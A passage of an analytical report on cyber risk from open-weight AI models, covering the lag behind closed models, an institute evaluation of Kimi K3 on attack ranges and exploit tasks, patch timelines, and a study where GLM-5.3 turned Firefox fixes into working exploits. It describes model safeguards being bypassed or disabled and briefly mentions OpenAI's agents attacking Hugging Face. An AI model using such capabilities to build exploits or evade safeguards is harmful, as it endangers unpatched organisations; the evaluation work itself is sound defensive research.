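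Familiar test questions could also make open-weight models look closer to closed models than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of general ability, estimates that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. It adds that some hosting companies may run open-weight models badly, which would exaggerate the gap on private tests. Four to seven months is still a reasonable working estimate of the delay, but these measurements are too imprecise for planning to the month.

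### The joint evaluation of Kimi K3

The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July, shortly before Moonshot published its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests, the 32-step corporate range and the ExploitBench flaws in Chrome's V8 engine.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps on the range, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
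| Range completed | – | 1 of 10 runs | Up to 7 of 10 runs |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Ran its own code in V8, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 failed all 41 tasks. A model with a 7% chance of success at each would do that only about 5% of the time, so Kimi K3's true rate on flaws like these was probably lower than 7%. The range result is less certain, because one success in ten is compatible with a true rate of 2% or 40%. TechInformed points out that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so the averages don't mean that Kimi K3 is 60% as good as its rivals.

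A low success rate matters less with an open-weight model, because nobody can close the attacker's account after a failure. If each run had an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs. The range had no defenders to notice failed runs, but someone at Tarn might notice them by checking its alerts.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacking the range. The institutes had switched off the American models' filters to measure their full ability, so the comparison doesn't show what customers can get from those models. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, refuses nearly all advanced offensive requests. An attacker who can't get past those safeguards gets more help from a weaker model that complies.

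The evaluation was also narrow. UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone.

### Did filters stop the skill from being copied?

Kimi K3 was much closer to the American models on general tests than on exploits. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training its own model on the answers of Anthropic's Fable, a practice called distillation. Anthropic's filters would have kept advanced hacking out of those answers, and The Decoder suggests this explains the gap.

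If this is right, a provider's filters both block individual attackers and lengthen the delay by keeping offensive skill out of the next open-weight model.

The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin and starts from an accusation. Because of the June suspension, Fable 5 had been available for less than three weeks when Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. Moonshot therefore had little time to collect Fable 5's answers and train on them, although it could have used older Claude models for longer.

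A general shortage of practice would explain the result just as well. GLM-5.2 did even worse on ExploitBench, so Kimi K3's score was the best yet for an open-weight model. Open-weight models also don't always lag more at hacking than in general ability. In May, Epoch AI put their lag in general ability at four months, which is shorter than its figure for cyber. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a model from February at hacking and one from December in general ability.

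GLM-5.3 is the most useful comparison. Axios reports that its hacking improved without a new base model after Z.ai had it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Even if filters did keep the skill out of Kimi K3, a developer can still train for it directly. The protection would last only until one developer decided to do so, which in this case took about a month.

A better test of the hypothesis would cover other subjects that Claude's filters block, such as dangerous biology. If Kimi K3 were unusually weak at those too, but about as good as expected at similar subjects that the filters allow, copying would become the more likely explanation.

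### What six months buys

Suppose a developer gives defenders a powerful model on January 1 and an equally good open-weight model appears on July 1. The company that makes Tarn's gateway uses the first model to find a flaw on February 1 and publishes an update on April 1. Whether its customers are safe by July depends on how fast they install the update.

Verizon's median time for a complete fix was 43 days, which would end on May 14. Moody's was 87 days, which would end on June 27, just before the open-weight model arrives. If the company had found the flaw a month later and taken as long to repair it, Moody's median would end on July 27, almost four weeks after the model's arrival. Even then, half the installations would still not be completely fixed. Verizon's median is also probably too low, because it covers only the flaws that organisations fixed, about a quarter of those Verizon tracked.

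With a six-month delay, the outlook for different systems is roughly as follows.

| System | Likely position when the open-weight model arrives |
|---|---|
| Browsers that update themselves weekly | Mostly repaired, apart from very recent finds |
| Companies that patch at the median speed | Repaired if the maker found the flaw in the first month or two |
| Software that volunteers maintain | Often unrepaired; maintainers had patched 12% of Anthropic's reports after seven months |
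| Companies as slow as Tarn | Mostly exposed |
| Old industrial equipment that nobody can patch | Exposed, unless the owner disconnects it |

Firefox is the best case for patching. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in it in April 2026 with early access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both the models and better techniques for directing them. By contrast, older operational systems may be difficult to patch or unable to run modern security controls, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. More time to patch other software would not protect them. Peter Haigh of the NCSC advises taking systems like these offline and dealing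 with flaws in the rest "within hours, not days", Infosecurity Magazine reports.

But the delay would not protect Tarn all the way to July, because publishing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was. They only need a model that can work backwards from the repair, even if it could not have found the flaw by itself. Attackers were already quick at this before the latest models. In May 2025, NCSC's *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'* warned that the time from disclosure to exploitation had shrunk to days.

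Ament and colleagues tested how well an open-weight model can turn a software repair into an attack. They used Firefox, whose code is public, so a repair appears there before users receive it. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 the information available on the day of each release and up to 48 hours to build a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, at about $1,000 each, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Setting up and testing the experiment cost more than $100,000, so an attacker starting from nothing would have paid far more than $1,000 for the first success. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second flaw that Mozilla had not known about. Mozilla has since repaired it, which should make the next attack harder.

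A similar effort against Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because a better model or better instructions might succeed.

Unlike Firefox's maker, the maker of Tarn's gateway probably doesn't publish its source code, but secrecy protects software less than it used to. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 21 security updates for the core of Windows, whose source code is also private, and it turned eight of them into exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Nobody has reported the same test with an open-weight model. If one can do this, Tarn's danger begins within days of April 1, and the more flaws defenders find with their early access, the more such updates a slow company has to keep up with.

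So a delay helps most for organisations that install updates quickly. If closed models keep improving at the same rate, defenders who search their code with the newest one will always be about six months ahead of what attackers can download. Tarn gets very little from that lead, because an attacker can use a current open-weight model to exploit a flaw that Tarn has left unpatched since last year.

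### What happened when the weights arrived

GLM-5.3 provides early evidence of how much the delay mattered. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits a claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos Preview's level, and that more than a month after its release there was little public evidence of unusual harm. Building an exploit is also only one step in an attack, since someone using the Firefox exploit would still have to get victims to visit the page.

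A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, which some people called "Black October", followed within weeks. Lambert still largely stands by the claim but is now nervous about it, and doubts that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how companies maintain software.

Neither the quiet month nor the busy one is strong evidence. Victims may take months to discover an intrusion, and a surge in disclosures can mean that defenders are finding more flaws. Conditions had also changed between April and the release of GLM-5.3, because selected defenders had used Mythos Preview for months and had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with it, by Anthropic's count. A calm September could therefore be partly a result of the delay that Lambert thinks was unnecessary.

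Uren (2026) was more pessimistic, concluding in June that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over restricting Mythos moot. Restriction could no longer keep the ability from attackers permanently, but even a temporary restriction had substantial benefits, since Mozilla had already repaired more than a year's worth of bugs in a month.

### Zero Energy in 2027?

The same reasoning gives a rough date for an open-weight model that can solve AISI's hardened Zero Energy range. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model known to have solved it, on September 3, 2026. A delay of 4 to 7 months would put an open-weight model at that level between early January and early April 2027. Epoch AI's figure of 6 to 7 months would narrow that to March or early April.

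An occasional success could come sooner. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the 32-step range, in April, and Kimi K3 finished it once about three and a half months later. The wait could also be longer. AISI cautions that its figure doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the biggest recent jumps, and Zero Energy required original research that earlier ranges did not. In August GLM-5.3 was still behind GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench, and Sol never solved Zero Energy. The wait seems likely to end in 2027, plausibly in the first half of the year. A company that takes three months to install an update should therefore be changing how it works now.

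### Defenders who need the weights

Open weights also help defenders. An organisation can run an open-weight model on its own machines, so a hospital investigating an intrusion doesn't have to send its records to an AI company. Organisations can also adapt the model to their own systems. The developer can't change or withdraw their copy. That last advantage became much more important after the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. *Sovereign by necessity?* recommends open-weight models to smaller countries as a hedge against losing access, but warns that this hedge is more politically exposed than people assume.

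Hugging Face used open-weight models when it fought off OpenAI's agents in July, according to The Decoder. Tarn's penetration tester could also use one for defense. A tester who works alone can't get Anthropic's Red Team Access, but can download GLM-5.3 and check whether the gateway is open to attack.

The open-weight models were also cheaper to use. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost AISI $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. Attackers save just as much on each attempt, including those that fail.

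Defenders at large companies can usually get a better closed model through a verification programme, so they lose little if open-weight models arrive later. Delay mainly hurts small firms, independent testers and people in countries that might lose access. But small firms also tend to patch slowly, so they are most at risk from an early release.

A developer can reduce the conflict by giving defenders a head start before it publishes the weights. Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 while it held back the weights for two weeks, which is only a third of Verizon's median patching time. Three months would also cover the slower median, at least for flaws that the partners found and repaired in the first few days. The solo tester would still get the model eventually.
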